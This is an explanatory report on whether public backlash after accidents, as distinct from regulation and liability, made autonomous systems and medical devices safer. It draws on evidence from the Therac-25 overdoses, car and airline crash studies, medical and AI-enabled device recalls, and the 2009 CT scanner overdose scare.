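# Did public backlash after accidents make autonomous systems safer?

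## How backlash could improve safety, and how to tell whether it did

An autonomous system, such as a self-driving car or a drone, is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person directing each step. Computer-controlled medical devices usually leave more of the work to people, but they have a longer history of accidents, lawsuits and public alarm. When such a machine injures or kills someone, customers may stop buying it, investors may sell their shares in its maker, and neighbours may object to having it on their street. Regulators may issue orders, and victims may sue.

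Did hostility from customers, investors and neighbours make later machines safer, or did regulators and courts? The answer bears on an argument about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. If companies want people to adopt their models, and people avoid dangerous products, companies may make the models safe without much compulsion.

Backlash sometimes improved safety but seldom did so alone. Some of the best evidence that it helped comes from hospitals. Galasso and Luo's *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2019) found that after news of radiation overdoses from CT scanners in 2009, manufacturers developed more technology for limiting the dose, although the liability rules had not changed. The effect of backlash is harder to judge for driverless cars. They endanger people who never ride in them, and officials who can take them off the road have often intervened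 while the public was still angry.

Backlash is any hostile reaction to a firm or a technology after an accident, from customers, investors, the press or the wider public. Market rejection is a narrower reaction in which customers, investors or partners withdraw their money or stop using the product because of the accident. A week of angry headlines with steady sales is backlash without market rejection. The rejection loss is what market rejection costs the firm, excluding fines, damages and repairs. Regulation means the rules, permits, recalls and orders that a public authority can enforce, before or after anyone is harmed. Liability is the duty, enforced through lawsuits, to pay people one has harmed.

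### From an accident to a safer machine

Backlash improves safety only if six things happen in turn:

1. People learn of the accident.
2. They blame the firm that caused it.
3. Enough of them withdraw their custom or their money.
4. The withdrawal costs the firm a sum worth avoiding.
5. The firm changes how it designs, tests, staffs or monitors its product.
6. The change reduces harm.

Customers can abandon a product quickly once they know it is dangerous. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives examples. The market share of the painkiller Tylenol fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after contaminated capsules killed seven people. The juice maker Odwalla lost 90% of its sales in 1996 after bacteria in its products killed one person and made sixty others ill. Both harms were sudden and linked to a brand. When harm is small or rare, takes years to appear, or is hard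 to trace to a product, fewer customers notice and sales may not change. Market size also matters, because reporters and regulators monitor a popular car, while a fault in a local manufacturer's space heater might get a brief mention at most.

The public record of AI incidents is thin. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied 962 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mainly from news reports. Reporters favour surprising or controversial stories, so the database probably misses common, unremarkable harms. Firms add little information. The database's editors had tagged 163 reports as responses to an incident, but only about 3% of those were the kind of official statement they had set out to collect.

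People who know of an accident may still blame the wrong party. In car crashes, whom they blame depends largely on whether a human could have taken over. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, an experiment from 2022, found that participants held the driver mainly responsible even though they accepted that the driver had become less aware and less able to intervene. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed an automated vehicle more than a human driver in the same situation. These results are compatible because the first study concerns a human and a machine sharing a car, while the second compares a machine with a human driving alone. Together they suggest that a maker of driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human must supervise, can escape blame that a driverless-car company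 would attract for a similar crash.

People can also blame the software, which has no money or customers to lose. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, had 199 Americans act as jurors in invented cases of harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. About 36% of them assigned part of the fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27% to 73% of the relevant answers, depending on the counting method, some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user instead of the company running the system. These were mock verdicts, and shoppers choosing a chatbot may not reason as jurors do, but if they shifted blame in the same way, the company would be spared in the market as well as in court.

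Blame can also spread too widely. In two experiments with about 1,400 people, *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reported that one chatbot's immoral act lowered people's opinion of other AI systems. In 13 studies of AI used by governments, *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) found that people generalise from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more readily than from one official's failure to other officials. If customers punish the whole industry, careful firms share the loss with the careless one, which weakens the reward for being careful.

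Customers may even punish a firm for a fault its product does not have. Audi's American sales fell by 69% between 1985 and 1988 after reports that its cars accelerated on their own. A US study later attributed the acceleration to driver error.

Blame costs a firm nothing until somebody with money acts on it, and even a steep loss may not last. By the end of 1982, Tylenol had recovered to 24% of the market. Its maker, Johnson & Johnson, had introduced tamper-resistant packaging and given out coupons for free Tylenol. Only the packaging made the product safer, and the sales figures don't show how much of the recovery it caused.

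### The firm's calculation

Suppose the loss is real and the firm expects it. A firm that cares only about money takes a precaution when

C < Δp × (R + D + F)

where C is the cost of the precaution, Δp is the amount by which it lowers the probability of an accident, R is the rejection loss after an accident, D is the damages the firm expects to pay, and F is the penalties it expects from regulators. Society's version of the test puts the whole harm, H, in place of the bracket. The firm therefore has the right incentive when R, D and F together equal H, and too weak an incentive when they fall short.

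Suppose a precaution costs 1 million and cuts the chance of a 10 million harm from 20% to 5%. It reduces expected harm by 15% of 10 million, or 1.5 million, so it is worth buying. But if an accident would cost the firm only 4 million in lost business, the firm's expected saving is 15% of 4 million, or 0.6 million, and it declines. Adding 6 million in expected damages raises the saving to 1.5 million, so the firm buys the precaution. In this example, the firm breaks even when its losses from an accident would be about 6.7 million, whatever their source.

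| Situation (figures in millions) | Rejection loss | Expected damages | Firm's expected saving | Does it pay 1 million for the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers leave, nobody sues | 4 | 0 | 0.6 | No |
| Customers leave, victims sue | 4 | 6 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Customers leave, half the damages go unclaimed | 4 | 3 | 1.05 | Yes, barely |
| Customers stay, victims sue | 0 | 6 | 0.9 | No |

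The third row reflects a familiar weakness of liability. Some victims never sue and some firms cannot pay, as Shavell pointed out in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984). Backlash can also lead a firm to spend too much on precautions. If panicking customers would cost the firm 30 million, it would spend up to 4.5 million on a precaution that prevents 1.5 million of harm to society, or it might drop the product.

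Customers can reward safety without waiting for an accident. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a chainsaw guard that costs $25 and saves the user $100 in expected injuries. Buyers who understand this will pay $25 more for the saw, so the manufacturer will fit the guard. This is adoption pressure, the incentive to be safe in order to win and keep users. It depends on buyers knowing what the guard does. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that market incentives generally produce less safety than would be best because buyers seldom know enough.

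### Repair, conceal, relocate or exit

In the formula, the firm can avoid the loss only by taking the precaution. In practice, a firm facing backlash can repair the product or the way it operates, hide what happened, move elsewhere, or leave the business.

The optimistic argument depends on firms responding to backlash by making their products safer. Galasso and Luo work out when to expect this. A scare makes buyers willing to pay more for safe versions of a product and less for risky ones, so research money shifts towards safety. Total research rises if much safer designs are technically feasible, because the new spending on them outweighs what the firm cuts elsewhere. If the product is already about as safe as engineers can make it, total research falls, because the firm's response is mostly to cancel projects.

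Backlash gives firms a reason to hide accidents as well as to prevent them, since either can protect their sales. In the worked example, hiding an accident would save the firm the entire 4 million in lost business, and the incentive grows with the size of the loss. Cruise, a driverless-taxi company, withheld part of what happened in a 2023 crash from regulators. A firm can also move its tests to a place with looser rules or more tolerant neighbours, which shifts the danger to the people there.

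When a firm leaves the market, the danger from its product ends, but so does any good the product did. Galasso and Luo describe their earlier work on companies that supplied polymers for medical implants. When the suppliers' liability risk rose sharply, they restricted supply, and innovation in implants suffered badly. Lawsuits caused that cutback, but a collapse in sales could also make a firm withdraw its product. If a driverless car would have been safer than the human drivers it replaced, withdrawing it leads to more deaths.

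Some firms respond to backlash by repairing only their image. In the 1980s the American chemical industry became deeply unpopular, especially after the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% over the decade. In 1989 its trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices that required neither a specific level of pollution reduction nor outside inspection. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members between 1990 and 1996. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some statistical tests they improved more slowly.

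The programme did seem to improve the industry's standing with investors, though. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King tracked share prices after chemical accidents. An accident at one company took about 0.3% off the value of other firms in the industry before Bhopal and about 1.1% after it. Once Responsible Care existed, the loss was negligible, even though nobody had shown that joining made members clean up any faster. But emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have contributed by drawing attention to the firms outside it and pushing them to improve. They also measured pollution, not injuries, so they may have missed safety gains among members.

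King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which a close observer judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Unlike Responsible Care, the institute had a regulator's authority behind it. It could report a bad plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

### When the victim is a bystander

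A bystander is a person at risk from a product who neither bought it nor uses it, such as a pedestrian in front of a driverless taxi or a family under a drone's flight path. Polinsky and Shavell argue that a firm is less likely to lose customers for injuring bystanders than for injuring the customers themselves. A pizza parlour will lose customers if it gives them food poisoning, but probably not if its delivery drivers run over pedestrians, because the pizza is as good as before. Polinsky and Shavell also note that Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion in the quarter after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. That is weak evidence by itself, since changes in the price of oil also move an oil company's revenue and could hide a modest boycott. Their reasoning is harder to fault, and it carries more weight because they are sceptical of product liability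 in other cases. They argue that lawsuits by injured customers do too little good for their cost when the product is widely sold, but they find the case for liability stronger where firms injure strangers.

In the worked example, removing the 4 million rejection loss leaves the firm facing only 6 million in damages, so it no longer buys the precaution. Many incidents also harm bystanders. Richards and colleagues found that 39% of the incidents they studied harmed members of the public who were going about ordinary life and could not opt out, while 35% harmed users. The groups overlap, and a collection built from news reports cannot give the true proportions.

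Customers might still leave a firm that hurts strangers, out of decency or fear that they will be next. A passenger who reads that a robotaxi failed to detect a pedestrian may reasonably wonder what else it fails to detect. Bystanders can also vote and complain to the officials who decide whether the cars may run.

### Public anger and official orders

Public complaints make some cases hard to classify as either backlash or regulation. Suppose a city turns against a driverless-taxi company after a crash, and a week later the state suspends its permit. The officials used a legal power, and no boycott could have had the same effect overnight. But they might not have acted if nobody had complained.

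Nuclear power shows how hard it can be to tell whether backlash caused an outcome. Barnett and King wrote in 2008 that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania caused such lasting public concern that regulators had approved no new nuclear plants in the United States since. But regulators would also have approved none if utilities had stopped applying because reactors had become too expensive.

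It makes sense to count a permit suspension as regulation, because only an authority can impose one, and to ask separately whether public anger influenced the authority. Useful evidence includes the legal grounds in the order, the dates, whether the firm had already stopped voluntarily, and whether the same officials ignored a similar accident that drew no outcry. The distinction matters in practice because, if public anger works only through authorities that can withdraw permission, it will have much less effect on an industry that needs no permit.

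Polinsky and Shavell note that lawsuits can also bring a hidden danger to public attention, after which sales fall and regulators take notice. Where there is no firm to boycott, the public directs its anger at lawmakers. Richards and colleagues found that the incidents with no known developer or operator, most of them involving faked images or voices, prompted the greatest demand for legislation.

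### Five tests

To credit backlash with making a product safer, one needs an answer to each of these questions.

1. **Did rejection occur, and did it cost the firm something?** Angry coverage is not enough. The evidence has to be lost sales, lost partners, a lower share price or withdrawn investment, and fines and damages do not count towards it.
2. **Did safety practice change?** A new design, more testing or closer supervision qualifies. A pledge does not, as Responsible Care shows.
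3. **Was rejection the cause?** A regulator's order or a court case may explain the change. So may the engineers' own findings, because an accident exposes a fault that a conscientious firm would fix even if no customer ever heard of it. The best evidence comes from difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period.
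4. **Did the change last, and did it spread to rivals?** Galasso and Luo cite two studies of what recalls do to innovation. After recalls of medical devices, the recalling firm innovated less and its rivals more. After withdrawals of drugs, it was the reverse.
5. **Did harm fall?** The measure has to be harm relative to use, such as injuries per million miles, since a company that parks its cars will also have fewer crashes.

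The last test is often the hardest to pass, because serious accidents are rare. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, self-driving cars had covered around 15 million test miles on American public roads. Human drivers averaged one death per 86 million miles. Streetsblog USA's *Car Companies Failed at Regulating Themselves* cited a calculation by Daniel Malarkey of the Sightline Institute, a think tank, who put the chance that the cars were as safe as human drivers, and merely unlucky, at 16%. In fact, cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have had about a 16% chance of causing at least one death in that distance. That differs from the chance that the cars were that safe, which can't be determined from one death. Malarkey was more justified in saying that each company would need billions of test miles to prove statistically that its cars were substantially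 safer than people. Injuries and minor crashes are more common than deaths, so researchers can use them to compare safety sooner, provided that firms report them.

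## What accidents and recalls cost makers of cars, airlines and medical devices, from 1985

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died from the overdose or its complications. The hospitals that bought the machine had the expertise to find its faults and good reason to demand repairs, but the manufacturer resisted for well over a year. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits, letters and government records.

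### The Therac-25: hospitals against the manufacturer

The Therac-25 could treat a patient with either electrons or X-rays. It made X-rays by firing an electron beam at a target, using a current about 100 times stronger than in electron treatment. A rotating turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it could hit the patient directly. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left many of these protections out of the Therac-25 and relied on software.

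In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, then changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a programming error made it miss changes during most of that time. The turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) in less than a second, compared with about 200 in a normal treatment. The beam overwhelmed the dose monitors, so the screen showed too small a dose, along with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The operator was used to harmless faults interrupting treatment, so she pressed the key to continue, and the machine fired again.

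A different error caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington. The software skipped its check of the turntable whenever a counter was at zero. The software added one to the counter on each pass through a routine, but the counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator happened to press the "set" button when the counter was at zero, and the machine fired its full beam with no target in place.

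A physicist at the University of Chicago later found the Tyler error in the older Therac-20 too. When students typed in unusual ways, the error just blew fuses, because the hardware stopped the beam. The software error became lethal only after AECL removed that hardware protection.

| Date of overdose | Hospital's location | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | Told the hospital's physicist that the fault he suspected was impossible |
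| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | Blamed a switch, although it could not reproduce the failure |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Wrote that no malfunction could have caused the injury |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Said an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical problem |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Reproduced the overdose once the hospital's physicist had explained how |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | Found another software fault |

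AECL's reassurances made the accidents harder to recognise. After the Hamilton overdose, it altered the switch and announced that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. Staff at Yakima later cited that claim as a reason they had ruled out an overdose. In February 1986, AECL also told them that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although the patient in Georgia had sued it three months earlier and it knew about the Hamilton overdose.

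The hospitals did much of the investigating. After the second Tyler accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. It appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly, which AECL's engineers had not managed to do. Hospitals also formed a user group, complained that AECL was not keeping them informed, and compared the safety devices they had fitted themselves. AECL called one of these devices redundant, but the users disagreed. In March 1987 the users met AECL and the regulators and listed the repairs they wanted most. AECL adopted three of the hardware changes on the list.

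Requests alone had achieved little. In September 1985 a consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent sensor to confirm the turntable's position. The Canadian radiation authority asked for one in November, and the clinic's lawyer asked again in January 1986. AECL did not agree to fit one until February 1987, after the sixth overdose. The Canadian authority had also told AECL to make the machine end treatment after certain faults. AECL instead let operators press the key to continue three times instead of five.

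The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had more success. It declared the machine defective in May 1986 and rejected AECL's warning letter, which had told hospitals to remove a key from the keyboard without saying why. Over the next year it repeatedly sent back repair plans that lacked tests or details. These reviews delayed the repairs, and the final overdose happened while hospitals were still waiting for them. An AECL manager said the changes already planned would have prevented it. In February 1987 the American and Canadian authorities had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment with the machine, and the recommendation stayed in place until August. The final plan added hardware that could shut off the beam independently of the software.

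Leveson and Turner's chronology shows that users found the Tyler fault and proposed several of the best repairs, but that AECL accepted the most important ones only when regulators were insisting on a plan and patients were still being hurt. This supports a more modest claim than their conclusion that the repairs were "user driven" and that manufacturers have more incentive to satisfy customers than to satisfy government agencies. The hospitals put pressure on AECL by complaining and investigating, so the case shows that customers improved safety practice, but not that they did so by taking their business elsewhere.

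Fear of rejection may even have hindered the investigation. Leveson and Turner say that companies' fear of lawsuits and lost business makes it hard to learn the details of serious engineering mistakes. They suggest that governments could require every manufacturer to give users its accident history, so that no firm would gain by staying silent. From 1990, American hospitals had to report serious device incidents, as manufacturers and importers already did. The engineering lesson spread less reliably. In the 2017 retrospective *The Therac-25*, Leveson wrote that engineers still used hardware backups but often controlled them with software.

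### How an event study works

AECL belonged to the Canadian government, so it had no share price. For companies with traded shares, economists can estimate the cost of an accident with an event study, which compares the share price after the news with what it would probably have been without the news.

The researcher first uses an ordinary period before the accident to work out how the company's shares usually move with the stock market. The next step is to calculate the abnormal return on the day of the news, or over a few days around it:

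abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a is the share's usual return when the market is flat, and b is how strongly it responds to the market. Suppose a company is worth 10 billion, its a is zero and its b is 1.2. On the day it announces a recall, the market falls by 1% and the company's shares fall by 3%. The market's fall would explain a drop of 1.2%, so the abnormal return is −1.8%, or a loss of 180 million. A single share can drop for many reasons, so the researcher averages the abnormal returns over many recalls and tests whether the average could be due to chance.

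That 180 million is larger than the rejection loss because investors are also predicting repair costs, fines and damages. If the repairs will cost 15 million, the remaining 165 million still mixes lost sales with legal and regulatory costs. The method can also miss losses if investors heard about the defect a month before the announcement, because the price will already have fallen. The result is also a forecast by investors, who may be wrong about what customers will do.

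### Car recalls: how large was the penalty?

Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, applied this approach to recalls of cars and drugs. Shareholders lost far more than the firms spent repairing or replacing the products, about twelve times as much by one estimate. Jarrell and Peltzman considered such losses large enough to deter companies from selling hazardous products. They also found that rival car makers lost value.

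The finding for cars did not hold up well when Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the recalls in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*. They found little evidence of significant losses. This method suits cars poorly because large manufacturers announce recalls often, and investors learn little from a minor one. *Product Recalls and Security Prices* later gave the original result some support. It examined a much larger sample, 1,460 recalls that US agencies announced between 1990 and 2014 across several industries, and found abnormal losses for the recalling firms. Rivals made short-term gains, the opposite of what Jarrell and Peltzman had found. Whether a careful firm profits from a careless one's recall seems to depend on the industry and on whether customers think the defect is limited to one maker.

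Even a large loss deters only managers who take it into account. *The Rationale for Regulation* (Marcus and Bromiley, 1988) examines how the case for regulation depends on assumptions about how managers think. In the example above, a manager who believes that better testing would cut the chance of a recall by ten percentage points should pay up to 18 million for it, while one who expects a cut of only a tenth of a point should pay no more than 180,000. An overconfident manager can therefore neglect testing even when investors would punish the company severely, and AECL was very confident in its software.

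Recalls may have made cars safer. Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert studied 27 car makers between 1995 and 2011 in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*. They found that larger recalls led to fewer injuries and fewer recalls later, partly because the cars became more reliable. This is one of the few studies to link a change in the product to a change in harm. But regulators and the firms' own engineers also respond to recalls, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to market rejection.

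### Why airlines lost so little after crashes

Market discipline should be strong after a plane crash, because the crash is sudden and heavily reported, the airline's name is on the aircraft, and most of the victims are its customers. Insurance covers most of the airline's direct costs, but the airline can't insure against passengers choosing another carrier.

Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, compared demand after crashes with the demand each airline would otherwise have expected. They found that crashes had little or no effect on demand before the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and only weak signs of an effect afterwards. Deregulation let airlines compete more freely on routes and fares, which may have made it easier for nervous passengers to switch. The airlines' share prices fell by a statistically significant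 amount after a crash, but the loss was small compared with the crash's total cost to society.

*Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, by Moses and Savage, puts the average loss in share value after a crash at $4.5 million. It estimates that the temporary drop in demand was worth about 15% of one month's revenue, or around $40 million for an average-sized jet airline. The gap is hard to explain, since an airline that keeps to its schedule saves little money when seats are empty. Investors may have doubted that passengers would stay away, or the estimate of lost demand may have been imprecise. Either penalty looks inadequate. If a crash kills 100 people and society values preventing each death at only $1 million, the deaths alone cost $100 million, about 22 times the average loss to shareholders.

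Aircraft manufacturers faced a larger penalty than airlines. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, found an average loss of $21.3 million when a fatal crash raised doubts about the aircraft's structure. He tried to separate the effects of regulation and lawsuits from those of the market, and concluded that regulation and lawsuits could not account for the whole loss. Manufacturers probably lost more than airlines because a suspected structural defect could affect every aircraft of the same model, and because their customers are airlines, whose engineers can judge such a defect better than passengers can.

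However, a falling share price does not necessarily push an airline to improve maintenance or training. In *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga and Ornstein found large share price movements after accidents but attributed them to short-term trading by investors. They concluded that these losses gave airlines no direct motive to improve safety. If traders sell for a few days and then buy again, management can wait for the price to recover.

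### Medical device recalls: small penalties, costly delays

Thirumalai and Sinha (2011), in *Product Recalls in the Medical Device Industry*, found no significant market penalty overall for recalls from 2002 to 2005, contrary to their expectations. Hospitals and doctors, like the airlines that buy aircraft, know the product better than ordinary consumers do, so one might expect them to punish the maker of a bad device and investors to anticipate it. The cost varied with a firm's sales, range of products, growth prospects and mix of debt and shares, so some firms could have lost substantial sums even though the average loss was negligible.

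Thirumalai and Sinha also found that firms with more experience of recalls were less likely to have another, which they interpret as learning. If investors barely reacted to most recalls, fear of a falling share price is a poor explanation for that improvement. Engineers may have learned from the defects, or the FDA may have demanded changes. Lawsuits, which have a long history in this industry, may also have pushed firms to improve.

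Investors do seem to mind when a company delays a recall. *Health Innovation Professor's Research Finds CEO Stock Ownership Affects Medical Device Recall* (Ciciora, 2023) describes a study by Mukherjee, Ball, Darby and Ketchen of 2,144 recalls at 50 publicly traded device firms between 2002 and 2015. Waiting three more weeks to start a recall nearly doubled the average penalty. The effect was concentrated in recalls for severe defects and was not significant for minor ones. This is compatible with Thirumalai and Sinha's result, because most recalls could cost little while a late recall of a dangerous device costs much more, and a small penalty may still be small after doubling.

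The FDA can order a recall but rarely does, so executives usually decide whether to issue one. Those with the most to lose from a falling share price were slower to act. A 2% increase in the chief executive's shareholding was associated with a 26-day delay, during which patients remained exposed to the device. Mukherjee leaves open whether such delays are deliberate. An executive who hopes that a defect will never become public has a reason to wait, even though waiting costs shareholders more if a recall follows.

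### What a recall does to the next product

A recall can also delay a firm's new products. The best-known example is Guidant, which recalled several of its implantable defibrillators in 2005 after patients died. These devices deliver a shock to correct a dangerous heart rhythm. Guidant did not submit its next model to the FDA for six years, while its main competitors, Medtronic and St. Jude Medical, submitted new models in quick succession.

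Ball, Macher and Stern (2019) looked for the same pattern across the industry in *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response*, the device study that Galasso and Luo cite. They matched moderate and severe recalls with applications for new products, using FDA data from 2003 to 2015. Most applications used the 510(k) route, in which a firm shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For these modest innovations, an increase of one standard deviation in a firm's own recent recalls delayed its next application by 75 days, while the same increase in competitors' recalls brought it forward by 42 days. A single recall of the same type of product delayed the next application by about 197 days.

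Results for major innovations, which usually need clinical trials, were less consistent. The overall effect was not statistically significant, although recalls of the same product were associated with long delays. That part of the study covered only 88 firms, compared with 1,318 in the other part.

A later version of the research, which the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition summarised for a seminar, found no evidence that firms used these delays to design safer devices. The time a firm took to submit its next product after a recall did not predict that product's quality. The researchers think it more likely that the recall distracted the firm, because engineers had to deal with the old device instead of working on new ones. If so, these firms responded differently from the CT scanner makers.

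The speed of rivals also doesn't prove that customers moved to safer products. In the later version, only competitors with a broad range of products or publicly traded shares submitted products sooner after a recall, by a little over two weeks. Ball and colleagues measured when firms submitted products to the FDA, so a rival that rushed out a mediocre device would count as having responded well. Still, the results suggest that competitors saw a recall as a chance to win business, which makes a recall more costly than the repairs alone.

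### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

The FDA has authorised hundreds of medical devices that use AI, many of them for analysing medical images. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published in August 2025, matched these devices with the agency's recall records. According to MedTech Dive, 60 of the 950 devices authorised by November 2024, or about 6%, had been recalled. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The total of 182 recall events counts each device separately when one recall covered several, so there were fewer distinct faults.

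An earlier count had similar results. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, from April 2025, found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, half of them within about 1.2 years of authorisation. Makers had reported clinical performance studies for only 13 of the 43, compared with about half of all the authorised devices.

That difference suggests that better testing before sale would have caught some of the faults. Nearly all the devices had come through the 510(k) route, which does not require prospective testing on people. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, from 2026, also found more recalls where information about clinical studies was missing. Devices that people had used incorrectly seemed to have a higher risk of recall too, though the estimate was very uncertain. This does not prove that the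 missing studies caused the recalls, since a firm that skips clinical testing may cut corners elsewhere.

TechTarget's *Public companies linked to 92% of AI medical device recalls* reported that publicly traded companies accounted for 92% of the recalls in the August 2025 study. Pressure from investors may lead these firms to launch products too early. Large companies also sell more devices to more hospitals, so more people may notice a fault. Either way, scrutiny from the stock market was not enough to keep the devices from needing correction soon after launch.

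The FDA had begun to ask makers of AI-enabled devices for more information before the August study appeared. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance on the data and documents it wanted. When Healthcare Brew (2025) asked about the study, the health department said it could not confirm the figures but remained committed to safe and effective devices.

It is much less clear whether buyers reacted. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps* warns that recalls may undermine doctors' and patients' confidence, but it did not measure that confidence or what hospitals bought. The other two studies of AI-enabled devices also counted recalls rather than lost customers. A software recall may require only an update, which a hospital can install without changing supplier. To tell whether recalls drove buyers away, researchers would need a difference-in-differences study of purchases, cancellations and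 use.

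## The CT scanner overdoses of 2009: public fear and safer machines

A scare over CT scanners in 2009 is the best evidence that public alarm can make a product safer, because researchers have compared changes in radiation safety with changes in other medical technology over the same years. The scanners had not malfunctioned, and hospitals kept buying from the same large manufacturers. But doctors and patients began to worry about a risk that many of them had overlooked, and manufacturers found that they could sell machines by reducing it.

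CT, or computed tomography, combines X-ray images taken from many angles into detailed pictures of the inside of the body. It takes seconds, while an MRI scan can take more than half an hour. Its main disadvantage is radiation. A chest CT delivers about 350 times the dose of an ordinary chest X-ray. Americans had more than 60 million CT scans in 2006, compared with about 3 million in 1980.

### How 206 patients received too much radiation

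In 2008, Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles changed the settings on a scanner so doctors could see blood flow in the brain more clearly. Health Imaging's *Cedars-Sinai explains CT perfusion radiation overexposure* quotes the hospital as blaming "a misunderstanding about an embedded default setting". Between February 2008 and August 2009, 206 patients received up to eight times the expected dose. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA CT overdose probe focuses on Cedars-Sinai*, their heads absorbed 3 to 4 gray instead of a maximum of 0.5. (One gray equals 100 rads, the unit used for the Therac-25 overdoses.) Diagnostic Imaging's *Custom CT protocol exposes Cedars-Sinai patients excessive dose* reported that the hospital discovered the error only when a patient complained of patchy hair loss.

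The FDA warned other hospitals on October 8, 2009. A week later, Walt Bogdanich of the *New York Times* reported on the overdoses and on a two-year-old boy in northern California whose scan had lasted 68 minutes instead of a few. The newspaper published more than 20 articles on medical radiation over the next two years. Some were about radiation therapy, which uses far stronger beams than CT.

The FDA's *Safety Investigation of CT Brain Perfusion Scans* (2010) eventually identified about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals. The scanners came from GE Healthcare and Toshiba. The FDA found that neither company had broken FDA rules and that the machines did not cause overexposure when hospitals followed the manufacturers' specifications. It also warned that overdoses too small to cause hair loss or red skin could go unnoticed.

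Surveys suggest that beliefs about the radiation dose and cancer risk from CT scans changed a great deal between 2002 and 2012. In 2002, 47% of radiologists, 9% of emergency doctors and 3% of patients thought a CT scan raised lifetime cancer risk. About three quarters of the doctors in both groups greatly underestimated the dose. By 2010, 25% of patients believed there was a cancer risk. In a 2012 survey, nearly all the doctors knew of the possible risk from a head scan, and only 25% underestimated the dose.

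However, the surveys covered different groups, and the 2012 survey concerned emergency care for children, who are more vulnerable to radiation. Scientists had also warned about medical radiation before the newspapers did. *Medical Radiation Exposure Fell in the U.S. from 2006 to 2016* (2020), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a 2008 report that found a sixfold rise in Americans' medical radiation exposure since 1980. Fred Mettler, a radiologist, said the increase "woke everybody up to the problem". Some of the change in beliefs may therefore have come before the overdoses became news.

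### Counting safety patents

Galasso and Luo used patents to measure where manufacturers directed their research. The US patent office sorts inventions into narrow subclasses, and 140 of these cover equipment that uses radiation for diagnosis. *Online Appendices* (Galasso and Luo, 2020) lists the eight that they classified as safety technology, which include shielding, controlling exposure, adjusting settings to the patient's size and detecting faults. The other 132 cover everything else about the machines.

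They counted the patents that companies applied for in each subclass from 2005 to 2015, including only applications that the patent office later granted. They then used difference-in-differences to estimate how much safety patenting had risen relative to the rest:

patents in a subclass in a given year = the subclass's usual level + the change common to all subclasses that year + β + unexplained variation

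The β term applies only to the eight safety subclasses, and only from 2010 onwards. Subtracting each subclass's usual level accounts for some fields always producing more patents than others, and subtracting the common change accounts for anything that affected the whole industry, such as a recession. β is the extra patenting in safety after the scare that remains.

The estimate of β was 1.78 patents per subclass per year. If the gap between safety and other subclasses had stayed the same as before 2010, each safety subclass would have averaged 1.63 patents a year. The actual average was about 3.41, an increase of 1.78 ÷ 1.63, or about 110%. The percentage is large because the starting point was low, and the increase amounts to around 14 extra patents a year across all eight subclasses. If the scare had made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

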